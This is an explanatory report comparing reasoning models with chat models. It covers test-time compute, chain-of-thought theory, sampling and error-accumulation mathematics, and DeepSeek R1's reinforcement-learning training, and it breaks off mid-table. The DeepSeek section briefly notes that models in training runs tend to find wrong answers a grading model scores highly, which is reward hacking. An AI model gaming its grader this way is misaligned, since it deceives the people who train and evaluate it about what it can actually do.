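# Reasoning models compared with chat models: multi-step inference, parallel sampling and persistent context

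## What a chat model does and what a reasoning system adds

A large language model is a program that continues text. A chat model is a language model tuned to follow instructions and answer directly. A reasoning model has been trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), to write out long reasoning before it answers. It usually runs inside software that may run it several times on the same task, give it tools, and keep its notes from one day to the next. The model and this software together make up a reasoning system. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Two years later, the flagship models of the large American companies all reason before they answer, at least on hard requests.

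The difference matters to anyone who must judge what an AI system could do in cyber operations, strategic planning, forecasting or military science. A test that allows one quick answer may reveal little about what the same model could do with hours to work. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, warns that reasoning can make it harder to know what a model is capable of.

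### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software uses those probabilities to choose one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 100-token answer takes 100 runs. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

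Training sets the probabilities, starting with the largest stage, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a vast body of text. The resulting model continues documents, so when given an exam question, it may well write another exam question instead of an answer. Instruction tuning turns it into a chat model. Developers train it on requests paired with good responses, and then usually on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, until the most likely continuation of a request is a helpful answer. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made chat models familiar.

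Tuning changes what the model writes, but the computation behind each token stays nearly constant. Every pass sends the text through the same stack of layers, whether the next token is "the" or a digit that determines the answer. If the model has to state the result of a hard calculation in its first token, the calculation must fit into a single pass. Writing intermediate steps eases this limit, because each token becomes input to the next pass and the model can use earlier results without recalculating them. A direct answer uses very little test-time compute, which is the computation used for answering rather than training and is usually measured in tokens or dollars.

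### Three additions

The first way to use more computation is a longer chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. The customer pays for them as output but does not see them. In a sample response in *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, 312 of the 348 output tokens were reasoning, leaving about a tenth for the visible answer. Extending one line of work, by longer reasoning or repeated revision, is called sequential scaling.

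Parallel sampling uses compute to make several independent attempts at the same task. A selection rule then picks one answer, using a vote, a test, or a second model as judge. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A rule that only picks among the attempts can't have a higher success rate than this, and a poor rule can have a much lower one.

Persistent context is task state that stays available over many steps or sessions. A model can take into account only what fits in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of a model from September 2026, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. Long tasks exceed even that window. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, a trade-press survey of AI agents, describes the usual remedy, a harness, which is software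 that assembles the prompt, runs the tools the model calls for, appends each result and calls the model again. When the history grows too long, the harness can replace it with a shorter summary. This is called compaction, and it risks losing details. A new session starts with no memory of its own, so for work that spans sessions, the harness can have the model keep a progress file that the next session reads first.

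Multi-step inference, parallel sampling and persistent context can each be used without the others. A user can sample a chat model a hundred times or ask a reasoning model a single question, and a chat model can keep a notes file. Products also differ in how they combine the three. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that with o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, the system discarded the reasoning after each turn of a conversation. From GPT-5.6 on, OpenAI feeds available reasoning from earlier turns back in by default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists persisted reasoning, compaction and the coordination of several agents as separate features, each with its own documentation.

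### One planning problem, four arrangements

Four engineers must cross a footbridge at night. The bridge holds two people at a time, and nobody may cross without the group's only lamp. Ana needs 2 minutes to cross, Ben 3, Chen 8 and Dora 11, and a pair moves at the pace of its slower member. How quickly can all four get across?

In this variant of an old puzzle, everyone can cross in 22 minutes if the two slowest people, Chen and Dora, go together, so that Chen's 8 minutes don't add to Dora's 11. Ana and Ben cross (3), Ana returns (2), Chen and Dora cross (11), Ben returns (3), and Ana and Ben cross again (3). The tempting wrong answer is 26 minutes, which comes from having Ana, the fastest, escort the others one by one and carry the lamp back (3 + 2 + 8 + 2 + 11).

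When a chat model answers directly, it reads about 90 tokens and writes a schedule of about 100. Both plans start with the same two moves and differ at the third. At that point the model must write either "Ana" or "Chen" without having written out a comparison of the total times. If the escort plan is the more likely continuation, the model answers 26 minutes, with a clear schedule and correct addition.

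*Long reasoning.* A reasoning model might write 1,500 tokens before answering. It works out the escort plan, in which Chen and Dora each make a separate long crossing, then tries sending them together and gets 22. It also finds that swapping the two return trips doesn't change the total. Then it writes a 100-token schedule, as before, but with the better plan. Google's *Gemini thinking* shows sample output for an easier puzzle about three people and three houses, with 297 tokens of reasoning and 171 of answer.

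*Ten attempts with a vote.* Suppose that the chat model answers ten times, using 1,000 tokens in all, and that six answers are 26, three are 22 and one is 19, from a schedule that breaks the rules. The vote returns 26, so the extra attempts haven't helped, even though three of the ten reached the right answer, 22. A short program that checks each schedule against the rules and keeps the fastest valid one would have returned 22 from the same attempts. If the reasoning model makes the ten attempts instead and eight of them reach 22, the vote returns the right answer, but it uses ten times as many tokens as a single attempt, which would probably have been right anyway.

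*Several sessions.* The engineers set out on the 22-minute plan. After five minutes Ben is on the far side with a sprained ankle, Ana is back with the lamp, and Ben now needs 7 minutes to cross. The model has to revise the plan in a second session. If the harness saved a note of about 150 tokens with the rules, the walking times and everyone's position, the model can work out that Ana should now escort Chen and then Dora, which takes 21 more minutes, compared with 25 for the old plan. If the model lacked the positions and solved the original puzzle again, it would send Ben over a bridge he has already crossed. The note supplies the facts the model needs to plan, but doesn't improve its planning skill.

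| Arrangement | Tokens read | Tokens written | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Direct answer | 90 | 100 | 0.5 cents | 26 minutes |
| One long chain of thought | 90 | 1,600 | 6.5 cents | 22 minutes |
| Ten direct answers and a vote | 900 | 1,000 | 5 cents | 26 minutes |
| Ten long chains and a vote | 900 | 16,000 | 65 cents | 22 minutes |
| Two reasoning sessions and a saved note | 290 | 3,350 | 14 cents | Correct revision |

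The token counts are rough estimates, and the outcomes are invented to show how each method works; a current flagship model would very likely solve a puzzle this small with any of them. The costs assume $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, the price that TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' price lists, gives for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Real tasks use far more tokens than the examples in the table, and so cost far more. Anthropic's *Effort*, another of its developer guides, recommends its second-highest setting for tasks of more than 30 minutes with token budgets in the millions.

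### From a prompting technique to a setting

Language models first produced long reasoning when users prompted them for it. In 2022 researchers at Google found that large models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt included a few examples with the intermediate steps written out, a technique they named chain-of-thought prompting. Others soon found that asking the model to think step by step was often enough. In the same year another Google group sampled many chains of thought for each problem and chose the most common answer, so parallel sampling also predates reasoning models.

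OpenAI built the technique into o1-preview's training instead of relying on the prompt. Pruet and colleagues describe an immediate jump in performance on many difficult problems. They also describe a second scaling law, beside the familiar one for training, in which results improved as the model used more compute to answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 at lower cost. DeepSeek published the model's weights and an account of its training, so other developers could build on both.

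Companies first sold reasoning models as a separate line from their chat models, but that division soon blurred. OpenAI's o3-mini, also from January 2025, had low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. A month later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet let users adjust the number of thinking tokens. Developers could set Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget to zero, though Google Cloud cautions that reasoning-style text might still appear in the visible output. GPT-5.1 did no reasoning unless the developer asked for it, according to Microsoft's reference page *ReasoningEffort type*.

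By November 2026 nearly every frontier model offered a choice of reasoning effort, but the most expensive ones no longer let users turn reasoning off. OpenAI notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests for no reasoning; the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept them. Anthropic keeps thinking always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, but lets developers disable it on the small Haiku 5.5 except at the two highest effort levels. Google's table lists low, medium and high thinking for Gemini 4 Argon, with no off setting. Models with public weights also offer a choice of effort. *Reasoning effort*, documentation from the hosting company Doubleword, lists every level from none to max for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

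The same weights can serve as a chat model for one request and a reasoning model for the next. Anthropic says that even when reasoning is "always on", the model may answer a simple factual question directly, and that no effort level guarantees reasoning on every request. Only the token count returned with a response shows whether the model reasoned.

Effort levels also aren't comparable across companies or models. Mühlbacher (2026), in *Caution*, a post for the forecasting company FutureSearch, points out that Claude's effort setting also changes how thoroughly the model acts, whereas the equivalents at OpenAI and Google mainly limit reasoning. Anthropic confirms that lower effort means fewer tool calls, and warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5. OpenAI also sells a "pro" mode, separate from the effort setting, which it describes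 only as more model work for the same final answer. A test result labelled "high effort" therefore means little unless the tester also reports the tokens or dollars, the number of attempts and the harness.

### New capability or higher spending

Two explanations fit this history. The first is that long reasoning and repeated attempts bring out abilities the underlying model already had, much as three of the ten quick answers to the footbridge problem were already right. If so, a chat model with enough attempts and a good selection rule should come close to a reasoning model, and who has the capability would depend on budget. The second is that training has given reasoning models ways of solving problems that a chat model would not find in any affordable number of quick answers. In that case, access to the trained model would matter more than money spent on an older one.

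The companies' remarks give mixed evidence on whether better results come from more computing. Pruet and colleagues write that many tasks impossible at low effort become achievable with enough computing. Yet Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often beats earlier models at the second-highest setting, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens. If those claims hold, something besides the amount of computing has improved. But these are vendors' claims about their own products, and they compare generations of models that differ in much more than their reasoning.

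A compute curve, which plots success rate against test-time compute, may distinguish the two readings where a single score cannot. If a chat model's curve under repeated sampling meets the reasoning model's at equal compute, that supports the first reading, and if it flattens out well below, that supports the second. For work that lasts hours or days, the corresponding measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Both measures are used here to test whether long reasoning, parallel attempts and persistent context add a new capability or use more compute to provide the old one.

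## Theory: what more steps, more samples and more memory can achieve

Part of the answer can be derived mathematically, without testing any particular model. Theorems about chains of thought establish what a model of a given design could compute in principle, with and without intermediate steps. For repeated attempts and long tasks, elementary probability is enough, and the formulas require little more than a success rate.

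### Computations that must happen in order

Five containers, A to E, stand in bays 1 to 5 of a depot, and a log lists every move. The task is to work out where each container is after a thousand entries. The first entry swaps the containers in bays 1 and 2, which changes the order from ABCDE to BACDE. The second moves the container in bay 2 to bay 3, the one in bay 3 to bay 5 and the one in bay 5 to bay 2, which gives BEADC. The same two moves in the opposite order give EABDC, so counting how often each move occurs isn't enough to find the final order.

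Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a permutation, and the 120 permutations of five things form the group S5. State tracking means working out a final state from a starting state and a list of changes. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a paper on language model design, gives chess as a natural example, with the moves as the changes and the board as the state.

A clerk would keep a note of the current arrangement and update it line by line, but a chat model that answers at once has no such note. Almost all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers, each of which can combine information from anywhere in the text. The model could merge the moves in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand entries need ten rounds of merging and a million need twenty, so longer logs need more rounds, while the number of layers stays the same.

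Computer scientists describe this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Multiplication and sorting are in this class. The class NC<sup>1</sup> allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the pairwise merging. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed earlier that a standard transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five things is as hard as any problem in NC<sup>1</sup>. Most specialists believe that NC<sup>1</sup> contains problems outside TC<sup>0</sup>, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable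 size can answer the container question at once for logs of every length.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved the same kind of limit for two more familiar tasks, evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a set of linear equations. To answer without writing out the working, a transformer of fixed depth would have to grow faster than any power of the problem's size. If it writes out the working, a transformer of constant size can solve both, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. Because each token is fed back in, the computation's effective depth grows with the length of the derivation.

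More generally, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to construct, for any circuit with T gates, a transformer that computes the same result with about T intermediate tokens, each holding the output of one gate. The tokens have to carry results, which explains why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly.

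Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on S5. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. To check whether chains help just by giving a model more correct intermediate results to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict those results without feeding them back in as input. On S5, only the models that wrote a chain did well.

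*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) relates how long the chain must be to the length of the input, n. The last column of the table ignores constant factors, which the theory does not specify.

| Intermediate tokens | What the model can solve in principle | Order of magnitude for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---:|
| None | Problems in TC<sup>0</sup> only | 0 |
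| Proportional to log n | Little more; no concrete problem known to benefit | 10 |
| Proportional to n | Any tracking task with a fixed set of states, such as the container log | 1,000 |
| Proportional to n² | Whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links | 1,000,000 |
| Any fixed power of n | Every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time | No single figure |

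A few steps of reasoning before the answer therefore add almost nothing on such problems, while a chain as long as the input helps a great deal. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that the longest chains probably take too much computation to run on a large model. Their constructions also use a slightly altered network design and an idealised form of attention, the operation by which a layer looks up earlier text.

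These theorems separate short computations from long ones. They apply equally to chat models and reasoning models, because a chat model that writes out a derivation gets the same extra depth. They also show that parallel sampling can't always replace a long chain. TC<sup>0</sup> circuits may contain majority gates, so a vote over many direct answers only adds one gate on top of shallow circuits. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved in 2025 that on some problems many short chains with a majority vote can't efficiently replace one long chain.

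This doesn't show that a current chat model would fail on a log of a thousand moves, because the limit concerns inputs of unbounded length, and ten rounds of merging might fit into a model with dozens of layers. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) notes that the bound doesn't establish why a model makes errors on inputs of ordinary length. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) also points out that a transformer can reread its whole input, so it can often look up a state that it would otherwise have to track. If every log entry named a container and the bay it went to, the last entry for container C would give its position. Circuit theory can't determine how much of cyber operations or strategic planning consists of long dependent computation and how much consists of lookup, which is an empirical question.

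### Why training may miss the solution

A proof of expressive power shows that suitable weights exist for a model. Training still has to find them from limited data, and it can end with any weights that fit that data. Merrill and Sabharwal say their positive results don't imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well.

Small experiments suggest that transformers can learn to solve multi-step problems when the training examples include the steps. Feng and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on arithmetic, equations and two textbook problems about sequences, using a million worked examples per dataset. The models reached nearly perfect accuracy, writing derivations of roughly 500 tokens for the hardest equations. Models trained on the same problems without the steps mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with more layers.

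A harder requirement is that a model trained on short problems should also solve long ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a one-layer transformer learns during training. The model learns to track states step by step, including in cases believed to lie outside TC<sup>0</sup>. When exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as with turning a dial, it can solve much longer problems than those it was trained on. When permutations move a single item around, many of them have the same effect on that item, and these draw the model's attention away from the relevant one. The model can then solve problems only up to a constant multiple of the training length. Further rounds of training on its own longer reasoning chains double the solvable length each time, up to a maximum set by the model's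 size.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) derive a broader limit in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. Under an idealised account of learning, and with a fixed vocabulary, a chain learned on short examples is guaranteed to carry over to arbitrarily longer ones only for problems within TC<sup>0</sup>. Long chains can solve problems beyond TC<sup>0</sup>, but training on short chains won't reliably teach a model to do so. The guarantee extends to anything a computer can calculate if the vocabulary includes a distinct label for every memory location and the chain records each change of value. In their experiments, these labels and records improved performance on longer problems.

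Changing the network doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) presents a modified transformer that tracks S5 better than a standard one, but after training on sequences of 1 to 16 permutations, it still fails on longer ones.

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, which often rewards only the final answer. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) show that whether this works depends on how much the correct operation at each step raises the chance of a correct final answer. They measure an operation's advantage as the ratio of that chance when the model picks the operation to the chance when it picks something else. If the ratio exceeds one, training makes the operation more likely. If the correct operations have a clear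 enough advantage throughout, training finds the right chain of operations in a number of rounds that grows with the square of the chain's length. Otherwise, training can take exponentially long or settle on a wrong chain.

In the container log, the advantage can vanish if the model updates the arrangement correctly at entry 500 but gets most other entries wrong. The final arrangement will almost always be wrong, so training will almost never reward the correct update. A stronger starting model would complete the rest of the chain correctly often enough for training to reinforce that update. Reinforcement can therefore succeed on one base model and fail on a weaker one with the same rewards. The analysis assumes that the model already has the individual skills and that training only changes when it uses them, so it can't show whether reinforcement creates new skills.

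### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose that a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. Coverage is the chance that this doesn't happen:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If a model solves a task with probability p = 0.2 on each attempt, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.11, so coverage at k = 10 is 89%. Coverage is 67% with five attempts and 99% with twenty. When p is small, 90% coverage takes about 2.3/p attempts, which is 230 for a task the model solves 1% of the time and 2,300 for one it solves 0.1% of the time.

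A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so its average coverage rises more slowly than the coverage formula predicts from the average p. Suppose a model solves half the tasks 39% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Its average is again 20%. After ten attempts, it has solved 99% of the easier tasks but only 10% of the harder ones, for an average of 54%, compared with 89% for a model with p = 0.2 on every task. After a hundred attempts, the averages are 82% and practically 100%. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves that putting the average success rate into the coverage formula never underestimates average coverage, and overestimates it whenever difficulty varies and k is above one.

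When tasks span many levels of difficulty, the slowdown can follow a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attempts by the Pythia family of language models at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. Across all the problems, the shortfall from full coverage fell only in proportion to k<sup>−b</sup>, for some constant b. For example, if the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). It then takes 9 attempts to reach a 10% failure rate and 99 to reach 1%. For a single task with p = 0.5, nine attempts bring the failure rate down to 0.2%.

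Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the constant b is smaller when more tasks have success rates close to zero. With a smaller b, each further gain takes more attempts. Halving the failures takes twice as many attempts at b = 1 and four times as many at b = 0.5. In tests on synthetic data, estimating b by first estimating the spread of difficulty gave about a tenth of the error that came from fitting a line to the average curve.

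Tests for dangerous capabilities can miss rare successes on the hardest tasks. If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, there is a 37% chance that it will fail all of the first 100. An evaluator who sees no successes in 100 attempts therefore can't tell whether the model has a rare ability or none. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who can afford 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

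The formula requires independent attempts. Fresh attempts by the same model at the same task meet this requirement fairly well, since a shared blind spot is already reflected in a low p. Repeated revisions do not meet it. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) shows a model answering a competition problem again with its earlier answers in view. Its seventh and eighth solutions were nearly the same, and both gave 147 instead of the correct 735. Eight such revisions may be little better than one attempt.

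### Picking the right answer

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) states that treating coverage as performance assumes a perfect verifier, which recognises every correct answer and accepts no wrong one. In the container problem, each random guess has a 1 in 120 chance of naming the right arrangement, so 500 guesses give coverage of 98%. But to recognise the right one, the verifier would have to work through the log itself, and the coverage figure leaves out that work.

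Small errors in checking matter most when correct answers are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Of every 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 17% of the time. Running more attempts makes the checker more likely to accept something, but the share of accepted answers that are right stays at 17%. Software tests can also accept wrong answers. In the coding problems that Gu and colleagues used, a program could pass the public tests the model could see and still fail the hidden ones that decided the score.

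When no checker exists, the usual substitute is a majority vote, which converges on the most common answer even if that answer is wrong. Suppose that 30% of attempts give the right answer, 40% share one wrong answer, and the other 30% scatter over many others. With 100 attempts, the right answer still wins the vote by chance about 11% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, it wins less than 0.01% of the time. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, passes 97% after ten attempts, so the vote usually rejects a right answer that the system has almost certainly found.

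A large enough vote will almost always pick the right answer if that answer is more common than each wrong one, even without a majority. For example, 30% of attempts might be right while no single wrong answer exceeds 20%. On a benchmark, voting raises accuracy on tasks where the right answer leads and lowers it where a wrong answer leads, so the overall score levels off at the share of tasks where the right answer leads. Voting entrenches tempting mistakes, such as the 26-minute plan for the footbridge. Probability theory can't predict how often models share such mistakes or how good real checkers are, so controlled tests have to measure both.

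### How errors add up over a long task

Repeated sampling succeeds if any attempt does, whereas a long task in which errors aren't repaired succeeds only if every step does. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, all n steps succeed with probability r<sup>n</sup>. A 100-step task therefore succeeds 37% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and 90% of the time when each is 99.9% reliable.

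Solved for task length, the formula shows that a system completes a task of about 0.69/(1 − r) steps half the time. That is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 at 99.9%. This tenfold cut in the error rate makes the manageable task ten times longer but raises single-step accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The time horizon can therefore grow quickly while scores on short benchmarks barely change. Long derivations require even higher reliability, since a model needs 99.998% per token to complete 500 tokens without a mistake 99% of the time.

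The calculation assumes a constant error rate, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Kraus and colleagues list studies of algorithmic, logic and planning tasks in which transformers' accuracy dropped sharply as chains grew longer. For example, a system's error rate might rise evenly from 0.1% at the first step to 1.9% at step 100. Someone who tested only the first ten steps would measure an average error rate of about 0.18% and predict an 83% chance of success over the full task, when the true chance is 37%.

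Variation between tasks has the opposite effect. If half of a system's tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 1.9%, the average is 1%. The system completes about 90% of the easier 100-step tasks and 15% of the harder ones, or 53% overall, compared with 37% if every task had the average rate. So even an accurate average error rate per step is not enough to forecast long runs.

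The formula also assumes that any mistake ruins the final result. This is true of the container log, where one wrong update makes every later arrangement wrong unless another mistake happens to cancel it. In most work, mistakes can often be corrected, as when a programmer misspells a variable, sees an error message and fixes it.

### What repair and saved state change

Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time, notices nine out of ten of its mistakes immediately, and repeats those steps until the results pass its check. About one step in a thousand then ends in an unnoticed mistake, so a 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 37% without checking. The repeated steps add only about 1% to the computation. Checking helps as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many errors. Over 1,000 steps, however, the unnoticed mistakes reduce the success rate to 36%.

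How soon the system detects a mistake matters as much as whether it detects it at all. The next table shows the expected work for a 1,000-step task at 99% reliability, assuming the check is perfect and the system can return to the last state that passed.

| When the system checks its work | Steps it repeats after a failed check | Expected total steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| After every step | 1 | 1,010 |
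| After every 100 steps | 100 | 2,700 |
| Only at the end | 1,000 | 23 million |

With a check only at the end, the whole run is a single attempt with a success probability p of about 0.00004, and the system has to sample complete runs until one has no errors. Saving a verified state every 100 steps makes this impractical task feasible, and it then takes less than three times the minimum number of steps. Long reasoning, repeated attempts and persistent context thus make each other more useful. Reasoning raises the reliability of each step, sampling provides new attempts at a failed stretch, and the saved state keeps those attempts short.

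This kind of repair needs steps that the system can undo. A programmer can restore an earlier version of the software, but an intruder can't undo setting off an alarm, and a negotiator can't take back the wrong message. The original formula, r<sup>n</sup>, remains the better guide for irreversible steps.

The saved state must also contain enough to continue. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, a model's working memory beyond its input is limited to roughly what it has written, so a longer chain provides more memory as well as more computation. For the container log, five letters in order can replace any number of past entries. If compaction deletes the log but keeps those letters, the model loses nothing it needs. If it keeps only a summary of the moves without the current arrangement, the model cannot recover that arrangement by rereading or by further reasoning. *Learning to Read Events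 for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* observes that a model usually reads a single event correctly but makes mistakes when combining many. It separates these two jobs and calls the combined system an exact-state layer. This is possible when someone can define the state in advance. Nobody can list beforehand everything a model will need to remember during a month-long intrusion or a military plan, so the quality of its notes there depends on its own judgement of what will matter later.

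## Training experiments: how models learn to reason at length

Theory doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or only changes how it uses the ones it has. Researchers can test this by further training a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and comparing it before and after. DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case among large models. DeepSeek first described it in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) then published a peer-reviewed account in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. A longer revision of the preprint, also titled *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds many of the training settings.

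*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the method to two earlier approaches. One sampled many solutions and had a trained checker evaluate them. The other, STaR (2022), trained a model on its own explanations, keeping only those that led to correct answers.

### One training step

DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, a model trained only by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A short template has the model write its reasoning and then its answer, without prescribing how to reason. The model writes 16 answers to each question. For mathematics, a program compares each final answer with the reference answer, and for code it runs a set of tests. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A second, equally weighted reward depends only on whether the reasoning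 and the answer are in the right places.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward, ignoring the format reward, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The update changes the model's weights to make the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. All tokens in an answer share its advantage, so if a correct answer starts badly and recovers, the update reinforces the bad start as well as the recovery.

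GRPO keeps updates small in two ways. It limits how much changing an answer's probability can raise the training objective within one update, and it subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still move far from its starting point over a long run.

A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is about +2.65. If none is correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. R1-Zero's training was large enough to tolerate this waste. Each step used 32 questions and 512 answers, so 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million answers.

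DeepSeek graded answers with fixed rules instead of a second model because models in large training runs tend to find incorrect answers that a grading model scores highly. For the same reason, it left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to determine automatically.

### What changed in R1-Zero

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Guo and colleagues report that its average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the first preprint gave the final figure as 71.0%. Both versions report 86.7% with a majority vote and identical scores on two other benchmarks, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, so DeepSeek may have measured much the same model under different settings. The discrepancy amounts to about two of the exam's 30 problems, which is small compared with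 the gain.

Over the same run, responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not include length. The *Nature* article attributes the growth to "intrinsic adaptation" alone, but the revised preprint shows that DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so some of the improvement came from letting the model write more.

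The model also began to check its work and try alternatives. Midway through training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" more often in its reasoning, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, peer reviewers got the company to tone down its anthropomorphic descriptions and explain more about the training data.

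Those data complicate the claim that the model discovered reasoning by itself. In the revised preprint, DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had read a large amount of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concludes that this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. This fits the view that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the base model already has.

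### Where the reward reaches

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. For R1, the released product, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on several thousand readable examples. AIME accuracy after this stage was 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's. A round of reinforcement learning raised it to 74.0%. DeepSeek then trained the model on a large set of selected answers and ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, after which R1 scored 79.8%. The extra stages barely improved on R1-Zero's mathematics, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models answer people's general requests, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

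The friendly first-person style of R1's reasoning also came from these stages. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational tone, and another model rewrote more in the same tone. DeepSeek warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

Gains were largest where the reward was easy to compute. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2% on AIME, about half of R1's score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, R1 led by only 7 points, 49.2% to 42.0%. DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because they take so long to evaluate.

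*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this type of training as fundamentally limited to tasks with checkable answers. Parts of cyber operations meet that condition, since a program can confirm that an exploit gave access to a test machine. A forecast can be scored once the event has happened, which may take months. A campaign plan or a negotiating strategy may never have a reference answer, so improvement would have to come from skills that carry over from other subjects or from a less reliable judge.

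### Copying reasoning into smaller models

Developers can use a model that reasons at length to train smaller models through distillation. They collect the stronger model's responses and train a smaller model to predict them token by token, as in ordinary instruction tuning. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 contained reasoning that had led to a correct answer. It used them to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, without reinforcement learning, and published them with R1.

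DeepSeek also trained a model with 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) using only reinforcement learning. After more than 10,000 training steps, it still did much worse than the distilled model of the same size. The table's scores come from the first preprint and show the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
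|---|---:|---:|---:|
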